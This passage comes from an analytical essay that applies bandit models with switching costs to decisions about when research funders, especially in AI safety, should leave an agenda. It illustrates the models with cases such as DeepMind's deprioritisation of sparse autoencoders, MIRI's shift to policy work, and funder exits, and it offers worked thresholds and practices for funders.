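A small project on the challenger can provide evidence without the cost of a full move. Suppose the funder is backing the proven agenda, which yields 0.8 a year, and can spend a tenth of its budget on a one-year pilot of the speculative one. It gives up 0.08 in output and pays 0.05 to set up the pilot. The pilot's result is positive with probability 0.8 if the speculative agenda works and 0.1 if it doesn't.

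At a credence of 0.5, a positive result has a 45 per cent chance and would raise the credence to 0.89. Moving would then be worth 8.59, against 8 for staying. The pilot is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.59, or 0.24, for a cost of 0.13. Repeating the calculation at other credences gives the best choice for a funder that can run one pilot:

| Credence that the speculative agenda works | Without a pilot | With a pilot available |
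|---|---|---|
| below 0.39 | stay | stay |
| 0.39 to 0.73 | stay | run the pilot |
| 0.73 to 0.85 | move | run the pilot |
| above 0.85 | move | move |

The pilot must be informative enough to change the decision. The early result from previous sections, positive with probability 0.6 if the agenda works and 0.2 otherwise, would be worth only 0.03 at a credence of 0.5. A positive result would raise the credence only to 0.75, barely past the point where moving is worthwhile. Some agendas produce no useful evidence below a certain scale, and a pilot may fail because the people running it are new to the agenda.

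Pilots thus greatly lower the credence at which the funder should start spending on the challenger, but raise the credence at which it should move all its money there. Between these two thresholds, it should keep most of its money on the incumbent.

### Agendas that change while idle

The Gittins theorem assumes that an arm does not change while idle. Guha, Munagala and Shi (2007), in *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems*, study arms that switch between a good and a bad state whether or not anyone plays them. The player sees an arm's state only by playing it, so the player's knowledge of the other arms goes out of date. Guha and colleagues give a simple policy that earns at least about half of the best possible long-run average reward, and extend the method to switching costs and to a version in which the player must pay to inspect an arm.

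Suppose a funder dropped an agenda because of a technical obstacle, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody else removes it for good. After five years without news, the funder's credence that the agenda would now work should be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, which is enough to justify the pilot above. It takes 13 years to reach 0.73, the threshold for a full move. These dates are rough, because the thresholds are calculated as if failure were final, but they show why a funder should retest old failures cheaply.

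Decay, by contrast, favors staying. If a year away reduces the old team's yield from 0.8 to 0.7 a year, the funder loses an extra 0.1 every year after a failed trial. The credence needed to leave then rises from 0.73 to 0.78, as it would if the cost of return doubled.

New AI systems can change both the value of an agenda and the cost of starting it. Suppose better coding tools will cut the switching cost from 1 to 0.5 next year. The band will then narrow from between 0.19 and 0.73 to between 0.23 and 0.54. But a funder on the proven agenda should not switch this year, even if it is certain that the speculative one works, because waiting gives up 0.2 in output and saves 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 in switching costs. The expected fall in the switching cost therefore widens the band this year. The overall effect of change in idle agendas is undetermined, since improvement and decay push in opposite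 directions.

### Agendas that stand or fall together

Research agendas often share an assumption, a method or a type of model. Suppose two agendas both depend on an assumption that has a 60 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda independently has a 50 per cent chance of working, so the funder's initial credence in each is 0.30. If the first fails, the probability that the assumption holds drops to 0.43, and the credence in the second agenda drops to 0.21. If a success is worth 10 and the funder has no other option, the most it should pay to enter the second agenda falls from 3 to 2.1.

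With rival agendas, by contrast, the failure of one makes the other more likely to succeed. If exactly one of two approaches can work, and the first has a 30 per cent chance of being that one, the second is certain to work once the first has failed. The funder should then pay up to 10 to enter it, compared with 7 before.

Shared assumptions therefore widen the band between related agendas, because bad news about the incumbent also counts against the challenger. This effect doesn't apply when the challenger is unrelated. The band narrows when the agendas are rivals, because evidence against one supports the other. A funder also has to weigh correlation against switching costs, because the agendas that are easiest to move to, since they use the same skills and tools, are often the most likely to fail for the same reason.

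### Payoffs that come only at the finish

Some agendas yield little until they pass a threshold. A method for checking an AI system's reasoning may be of no practical use until it is reliable enough to depend on. Suppose an agenda yields nothing until its last year of work, when it delivers a result worth 5, and that the time remaining is known. Glazebrook and Minty's ratio then divides the discounted prize by the discounted years of work:

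| Years of work left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index at β = 0.9 | 5.00 | 2.37 | 1.49 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Suppose again that the alternative yields a sure 0.8 a year, and that entering either agenda costs 1. A direct comparison of the plans shows that a funder already working towards the result should continue if five years or fewer remain, while a funder on the sure agenda should switch only if three years or fewer remain.

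Each year of steady progress strengthens the case for continuing, even though the agenda has produced nothing yet. If a year's work instead shows that the agenda is seven years from finishing rather than five, the index drops to 0.51 and the funder should leave. The decision should depend on the time remaining, which neither the lack of output nor the years already spent measures.

Being near the finish can also justify concentrating resources. If a second team would cut the remaining time from four years to two, the index would rise from 1.06 to 1.18 per team-year, because the result would come sooner. Threshold payoffs weaken the case for staying with an agenda when it is far from finished and strengthen it when it is close.

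### Rewards seen late and through proxies

In the bandit model, each year's reward is also the evidence for judging the arm. A research funder instead sees papers, benchmark results and other researchers' opinions, and may learn only much later whether the work was useful.

Suppose the early result above (0.6 against 0.2) is the true state of a project, but the funder sees only a proxy that matches it 80 per cent of the time. The proxy is positive with probability 0.56 if the agenda works and 0.32 if it doesn't. Its Bayes factor is therefore 1.75 instead of 3, and the funder learns about as much from two independent positive proxies as from one true positive result. The credences at which the funder should switch stay the same, but it takes more reports to reach them, so the band is wider when measured in reports.

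Delay affects the thresholds. In the earlier example of a three-year trial, the band started higher and narrower than for a one-year trial, then widened as the answer approached.

### When others can run the experiment

A funder that can read other groups' results has a reason to wait for them. If every funder waits, the results may not come. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) analyses this problem with several players who face the same uncertain arm and see one another's results. Information is then a public good, and each player would like the others to do the experimenting. Bolton and Harris also describe an opposite force, the encouragement effect. A player may experiment more today because a good result would bring others in sooner, and the first player could use the information they produce.

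Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, found an exact solution for a simpler case. Each of N players divides a budget between a safe arm that yields s a year and a risky arm. The risky arm is either good for everyone, with successes that arrive at random and average g a year, or bad for everyone and never succeeds. One success settles the question for all. Each year without a success lowers the shared credence, and players who cooperate should give up when it falls to

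**μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs],**

where μ is the yearly interest rate divided by the yearly rate of successes on a good arm. For a single player, N = 1.

The running example has s = 0.8 and g = 1. With an interest rate of 10 per cent and an average of one success a year, μ is 0.1. If five funders act separately and all behave alike, their formulas give the middle column of this table:

| | One funder | Five acting separately | Five cooperating |
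|---|---|---|---|
| Credence at which work stops | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Full budgets on the risky agenda at a credence of 0.5 | 1 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Most work without a success, starting from 0.5 | 1.0 funder-years | 1.0 funder-years | 2.5 funder-years |
| Chance of missing a good agenda | 36% | 36% | 8% |

At a credence of 0.5, the five funders together spend about an eighth of what one funder would spend alone. Each divides its budget at credences between about 0.27 and 0.77, and commits all of it only above that range. Switching is free in this model, so the funders hold back entirely because of free-riding.

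There is no encouragement effect here because the pioneer learns everything it needs to know from the first success, after which work by others adds nothing. Keller and colleagues also find equilibria in which players take turns as the pioneer. Taking turns speeds up the work, and as the turns become more frequent, the total amount of work can approach the cooperative level, though it is still done too slowly. For research funders, each handover would incur a switching cost, so frequent turns would be expensive.

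How much funders are likely to free-ride depends on what they can respond to. Heidhues, Rady and Strack, in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, find that when all results are public, players stop at the same credence as a lone player, even if they can coordinate through a mediator. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) attributes much of the free-riding to the usual restriction that players respond only to their current shared belief. Players who can also respond to one another's past actions can eliminate free-riding in some cases and reduce it in others. Two funders use such a strategy when each supports a pilot only while the other does.

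Free information from elsewhere can add to the temptation to free-ride. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), players free-ride on a background signal as well as on one another. But results can attract more work when others can build on them. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, models exploration as creating public knowledge that makes later innovations better. Faster growth of that knowledge encourages everyone to explore more, which can offset much of the free-riding. In a simulation of scientists left to choose for themselves, Kummerfeld and Zollman found that encouraging unpopular, risky work would sometimes improve the outcome.

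When nobody has tried a challenger, free-riding raises the credence funders need before they commit fully, which widens the band. Encouragement and reciprocity narrow the band, and their strength depends on how the field shares results.

### Why a field can be more or less sticky than its funders

Even if every funder has a wide band, the field's total spending may move smoothly. Suppose 100 funders are on the proven agenda and their credences in the speculative one are spread evenly between 0.19 and the upper threshold of 0.73. A public result that raises every credence by 0.054 moves ten of them to the speculative agenda. If all 100 had started at 0.60, the first such result would have moved nobody, nor would the second, and the third would have moved all of them at once.

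Bertola and Caballero show that this holds in general for large groups with adjustment costs. If most shocks are particular to each member, the group's total behaves much as a single member's choice would if change were free, but if most shocks hit everyone together, the group is as sluggish as its members. Hamermesh, too, attributes smooth changes in total employment to adding up many plants whose employment each changes in jumps.

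If a field's funders have different priors, costs and sources of information, modest evidence should therefore lead a few of them to switch, even if most do not. If they read the same reports and share the same advisers, the field may not respond for years and then change direction all at once. If they are also waiting for one another to test the challenger, the field may stay with the incumbent longer than any of them would alone.

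## How strong should evidence be before a safety funder leaves an agenda?

No published work seems to apply bandit models with switching costs to AI safety funding, so any advice to safety funders is an inference from the general theory. The closest formal work is *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. It examines where extra computing power for safety should come from, which is a different decision from leaving one line of safety research for another.

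A safety funder may also have a deadline, unlike the funder in the earlier examples. Many people in the field expect that AI systems could transform the economy within a few years, and that safety research will be most valuable if it arrives before then.

### Switching before a deadline

Suppose that T years remain and that changing agendas loses D years of output while people retrain, recruit and build tools. If the incumbent produces 1 a year, staying yields T. A challenger that produces m a year yields m(T−D), so switching is worthwhile only if

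**m > T/(T−D).**

As an illustration, if a switch loses nine months (D = 0.75), the challenger must be 1.14 times as productive as the incumbent when six years remain, 1.33 times with three years left, and twice with eighteen months left.

A funder rarely knows how productive a challenger will be. Suppose the challenger will be either twice or half as productive as a well-understood incumbent, and the funder's credence in the better outcome is x. The challenger's expected productivity relative to the incumbent is then 2x + 0.5(1−x), or 0.5 + 1.5x. Setting this equal to T/(T−D) and solving for x gives the credence the funder needs to move. The same calculation for a funder already on the uncertain agenda gives the credence below which it should leave.

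| Years left | Productivity needed to justify a move | Adopt the uncertain agenda above | Leave it below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| any, free switching | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With eighteen months left, the band covers every possible credence, so a funder on the known agenda gains nothing by switching, even if the funder is certain that the other agenda is twice as good.

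This calculation leaves out the option to switch back, which matters when enough time remains. Suppose the funder has six years left, a year of work on the challenger reveals its quality, and returning also loses nine months. If the challenger disappoints, the funder has 4.25 years left and would produce 3.5 by returning or 2.1 by staying. The option to return lowers the credence needed to adopt the challenger from 0.43 to 0.31. If the funder starts with three years, only 1.25 remain after a disappointment. Returning would then produce 0.5 and staying about 0.6, so the funder would stay and the threshold would remain 0.56.

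A funder that is unsure of the deadline can use the average number of years remaining, as long as even the earliest plausible date is more than D away. If the deadline is equally likely to be eighteen months or six years away, the average is 3.75 years and the challenger must be 1.25 times as productive as the current agenda. This assumes that a year's output is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. A funder that thinks its work matters more if AI progress is fast should give the short horizon extra weight, which means the challenger must be even more productive to justify a switch.

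### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Several organisations have publicly explained why they changed direction. Their accounts describe what they knew and did, but cannot show that they chose well, because nobody knows what the abandoned work would have produced.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who study the inner workings of AI models, announced that they would give less priority to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could recognise. The team, like much of its field, had put a lot of effort into the technique, but had no list of a model's true concepts to check the features against.

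The team therefore looked for a practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious purposes later, SAEs should already make possible something that was hard to do without them. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the detector's training data. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity.

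The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs did help the team find flaws in its own dataset, although the team thought simpler methods might have found them too.

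The team called these results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It changed course because other groups had also reported failures in related tasks, such as removing knowledge from a model and steering its behaviour, while successes against good baselines were few and mostly in narrow settings. One of the parallel studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple methods could match the apparent advantages of SAEs. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also wrote the DeepMind report, so the two results are not fully independent.

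A rough calculation shows how a switching cost can make several failed tests necessary where one would otherwise be enough. Suppose three years remain, the funder's credence that the current agenda is good is 0.5, and a test is twice as likely to fail if the agenda is poor. If switching loses no time, the threshold for leaving is a credence of 0.33, which the funder reaches after one failure. If switching loses nine months, the threshold is 0.17. Independent failures lower the credence to 0.33, then 0.20, then 0.11, so three are needed to justify leaving. If the tests share a weakness, more are needed.

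The team kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring puzzling model behaviour, and said it could return to researching them if someone made real progress on their main flaws or found an important, tractable question for them. It moved to neighbouring topics, such as comparing the internals of different models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Its conclusions don't include how long the decision took or an estimate of the switching cost. That cost was probably modest, because the same people could use many of the same skills.

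Later evidence has not strengthened the case for the technique. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper on machine learning, tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. This supports the team's judgement about SAEs, but it doesn't show whether the new topics are better.

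### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000, made a larger change and took longer to make it. In 2017 it began a new research programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, and in 2023 made policy and public communication its priorities.

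More than two years passed between MIRI giving up on its old research agenda and settling on a new one. The bandit models assume the alternatives are already known. An organisation that must first find an alternative has a further switching cost, which in MIRI's case may have been larger than the cost of retraining.

Bourgon cites evidence about both the old agenda and the new one. On the old agenda, MIRI thought the whole field had made little progress relative to what was needed, and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. On the new one, politicians and the public had reacted better than MIRI expected to arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling that risk a global priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the change as growing pessimism about solving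 alignment in time and relatively more hope for international agreements.

Bourgon wrote that the new plan, policy efforts, seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. This is the right kind of comparison, because an agenda with poor prospects is still worth choosing if the others are worse. However, the evidence for the new plan was indirect, since a favourable reception for an article or at a hearing falls far short of an agreement between governments.

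One staff member dissented in the same document, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium to long term and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than public messages. In the model's terms, the dissenter thought MIRI's skills would lose much of their value in the move.

MIRI kept a small amount of alignment research and hired new teams for communications and technical governance. The clearest switching cost that MIRI (2024) reported was uncertain funding, since it did not know how many of the donors who had supported its research in 2019 would pay for policy work. It had $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, which is probably why it could afford to wind down the old programme before it had a replacement.

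A year later, MIRI (2025) reported a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, more productive meetings with policymakers and a communications team of about seven. Its reserves were heading for $10 million, and it was trying to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser for six years. According to its later account, it received $1.8 million from small donors and another $1.6 million in matching funds. The change of strategy may have put off some old supporters, but MIRI had called the target ambitious and had not run a fundraiser for years, so it could have missed the target anyway. In autumn 2026 MIRI's updates were still mainly about policy and public communication. It is much harder to observe whether the strategy has lowered the risk from AI than to count book sales or meetings.

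### How funders have left

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has given an unusually full account of leaving a field, though the field was US criminal justice reform. In *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, Robinson and Berger (2021) report that the programme had granted more than $130 million over six years. They praise its results and say it had influenced the field and attracted other donors. The funder left because it thought the same money would do more good in global health.

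Open Philanthropy published that argument in 2019 and discussed a new structure for the programme internally for more than a year before announcing the exit in November 2021. Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, notes that spending on the programme rose in 2019, as it did in other areas. So the funder did not start to withdraw as soon as it concluded that something else was better.

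The programme's staff moved to a new organisation, Just Impact, with about $50 million over three and a half years (Open Philanthropy's grant page now lists $52 million). That is roughly $14 million a year, about two thirds of the programme's average annual spending. Only part of this is a switching cost, because the money still supports useful work. If that work did half as much good per dollar as the alternative, the grant would give up $25 million worth of good, or slightly more than a year of the old budget. In return, the funder kept the team together, gave it time to find other donors and left open the possibility of further support.

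Funders in AI safety have also left an area by handing their work to another organisation. Open Philanthropy closed its programme for university groups and passed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, which trains and supports newcomers to the field. Open Philanthropy had wanted to move its small grants elsewhere for some time, but had no suitable organisation to take over funding these groups.

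The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made grants since 2017, closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF* gives several reasons: other funders now made many similar grants, the managers had better uses for their time, and some of the grants they liked most were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. The managers arranged to direct up to three quarters of the remaining money themselves, mostly through a new joint funding round, and to give the rest to a successor fund. Where applicants agreed, the managers transferred almost all the applications to the successor. According to the announcement, the successor took a new name because the old fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement.

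None of these exits involved a safety funder dropping a research agenda because evidence had gone against it, so they are better evidence about how to leave an agenda than about when to leave one.

### Arguments for a high bar and a low one

Specialists are scarce in AI safety. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and says organisations need time to hire and make plans. If a team breaks up, a funder may be unable to rebuild it before a deadline at any price. Grantees also need predictable funding. MIRI tries to hold two years of reserves so that it can hire people and begin long projects, and a funder known for sudden exits would make its grantees more reluctant to do either. Both arguments are about the size of D, so a funder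 should count them there and not add a further margin for caution.

Early results are also noisy, so a funder needs more of them to reach the same threshold. The errors can favour the incumbent agenda. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs". Those results disappeared when they tried harder to find a good simple method for comparison.

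Funders have sometimes done well by being patient. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project with five fellows. The project grew into MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. According to the letter, many of the funder's most important grantees did not look that way at first. But the letter's examples are successes, and a fair test would also count the grants that looked unpromising and stayed that way. The MATS example is also better evidence for making small early grants than for persisting with large ones.

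However, funders chose many of today's agendas on little evidence. The same letter describes the early AI grants as highly speculative and made without strategic clarity. If a funder's starting credence in an agenda was 0.4, evidence against it with a Bayes factor of about 3 is enough to lower that credence to a threshold of 0.17, compared with about 20 for a starting credence of 0.8. A long record of funding should raise the starting credence only if the work done in that time produced favourable evidence.

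Institutions also have an interest in continuing. The people best able to judge an agenda have usually built their careers on it, and a programme officer who closes a programme may lose influence or a job. The SAE researchers admit they "really wanted SAEs to win". They still reported results that went against their hopes, but a funder should not rely on researchers to do that. The bias inflates estimates of the incumbent's value and of D, so someone without a stake in the agenda should make those estimates.

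Fast progress in AI may strengthen a funder's reasons to review its agenda while weakening the case for changing it. New models can make old evidence about the agenda obsolete or make a competing agenda practical for the first time. Coefficient Giving's letter says that by early 2025 better models had made experimental safety research more tractable, and its technical safety grants more than tripled that year, from $46 million to $157 million. But if fast progress also leaves less time for safety research, a new agenda has fewer years to make up for the switching cost.

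Most arguments for requiring strong evidence before leaving an agenda are reasons not to disband a working team abruptly. They are much weaker reasons to give the team's agenda more money, or to send it new recruits who could start equally well elsewhere.

### Do AI research agents make it cheaper to change direction?

AI research agents, which plan and run experiments with little human help, could shorten the time a team needs to learn a new subject, reproduce earlier results and build tools. They are less likely to speed up contracts, recruitment or the process of earning a new community's trust.

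Within a single task, an agent can change plans without retraining or replacing anyone. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an agent system that divides a limited budget between testing alternative plans and developing promising ones. One experiment on eight research tasks varied only the rule for choosing which plan to work on next. The system's own rule earned a higher reward overall, although choosing plans at random did better on two tasks. How effort is divided therefore matters even when switching is easy.

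The experiment used scored benchmark tasks, and the agent chose among plans for one task, not among research agendas. The experiment doesn't measure what a human team would save by using agents to change fields.

The deadline formula at least shows how large the saving would have to be. Suppose that six of the nine months lost in a switch go to learning and tools, and the other three to recruitment and contracts. If agents halve the time needed for learning and tools, D falls from 0.75 to 0.5 years. With three years left, the credence needed to adopt the challenger falls from 0.56 to 0.47. With eighteen months left, it falls from 1 to 0.67, so a switch that could not have brought a gain before can now be worthwhile.

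But the required productivity, T/(T−D), depends only on the ratio of the transition time D to the time remaining T. If agents cut both D and T by a third, with T falling from three years to two, the required productivity is still 1.33. Agents make switching easier only if they shorten the transition proportionally more than they shorten the time remaining.

Agents may also change the value of the time lost in a switch. If they double a team's yearly output every year, whichever agenda it works on, then the incumbent would produce 1, 2 and 4 units over three years. Switching now would lose 0.75 of those 7 units, so the challenger would need to be only 1.12 times as productive to match the incumbent. The loss is small because the lost months come before the most productive ones. Switching in the third year would lose much more output.

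For now, at least one large funder is limited by its number of staff. *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that money goes unspent because the funder has too few people to investigate grants. The funder closed a request for proposals to free up time for creating new organisations, although it would have preferred to keep the request open as well. AI agents that could do part of the investigation would lower switching costs for funders as well as researchers.

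### Practices for funders

Funders should write down their rule for leaving an agenda before the results come in, so that they act on bad news instead of explaining it away. The rule should include the deciding result, its date, and the baseline method for the comparison. Funders should also state what would make them return, as the DeepMind team did for SAEs. Someone with no stake in the agenda should judge the result and be free to make an exception if the work has produced something valuable that the funder did not foresee.

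Under a deadline, a pilot also uses up time. With three years left and D = 0.75, the funder should move at a credence above 0.56. That threshold rises to 0.58 after a three-month pilot and 0.73 after a one-year pilot. Short pilots are therefore better if they are informative enough. Pilots are also better if they do some of the recruitment and tool-building that a full move would need. If a one-year pilot reduced D to 0.25, the threshold afterwards would be only 0.43. In its post introducing the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, EA Funds makes the related point that large grants to established organisations depend on somebody having made the first small ones.

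Scheduled reviews, which stop a funder from reacting to every bad result, can follow the natural dates that grants provide. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, grants typically last one to two years. A deadline also implies a last useful date for reconsidering an agenda. If no plausible challenger is more than m times as productive as the incumbent, a switch can pay only while

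**T > D × m/(m−1).**

With D = 0.75, the cutoff is 2.25 years before the deadline if the best challenger would be 1.5 times as productive as the incumbent, and 1.5 years before if it would be twice as productive. After the cutoff, the funder should stop comparing agendas and concentrate on getting results into use, unless the incumbent turns out to be useless or harmful.

Reviews also take up grantmakers' time. The recruitment post estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, or $2.5 million a month. Spending a month on renewing a $500,000 grant could delay several times that amount for others. A commenter who had been a temporary evaluator for another funder pointed out that such evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. The reply was that Coefficient Giving's new staff would probably spend most of their time on strategy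 and creating organisations, which takes more time and context. Small renewals may need only a quick check against the written threshold, with full reviews kept for large grants and for results close to that threshold.

New and existing grants need different thresholds. In the three-year example, a funder should continue an uncertain agenda that is already running if the funder's credence is above 0.17. If the funder has uncommitted money and would have to build a team for either agenda, both lose nine months and the threshold is 0.33. The threshold for moving an established team from the known agenda to the uncertain one is 0.56.

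| Decision, with three years left | Credence needed in the uncertain agenda |
|---|---|
| Renew a team already working on it | 0.17 |
| Build a new team for it, when the known agenda would need a new team too | 0.33 |
| Move a team to it from the known agenda | 0.56 |

The low bar for renewal should apply only to the team's current size. If a grantee with ten staff asks for money to employ thirty, the funder should judge the twenty extra posts as a new grant, since those people could be hired to work on something else. Otherwise, an agenda that barely deserves to continue could absorb most of a growing budget. This risk is real when budgets grow quickly. For example, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and related training in 2025 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

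A funder that leaves an agenda should compare the cost of an exit grant with the value of what it preserves. Notice and a handover are most valuable when the team would be hard to rebuild, when another funder might take over, or when the funder may want to return. A team whose members can easily move to the new agenda needs less of both, and each extra month they spend on the old agenda leaves less time for the new one before the deadline.
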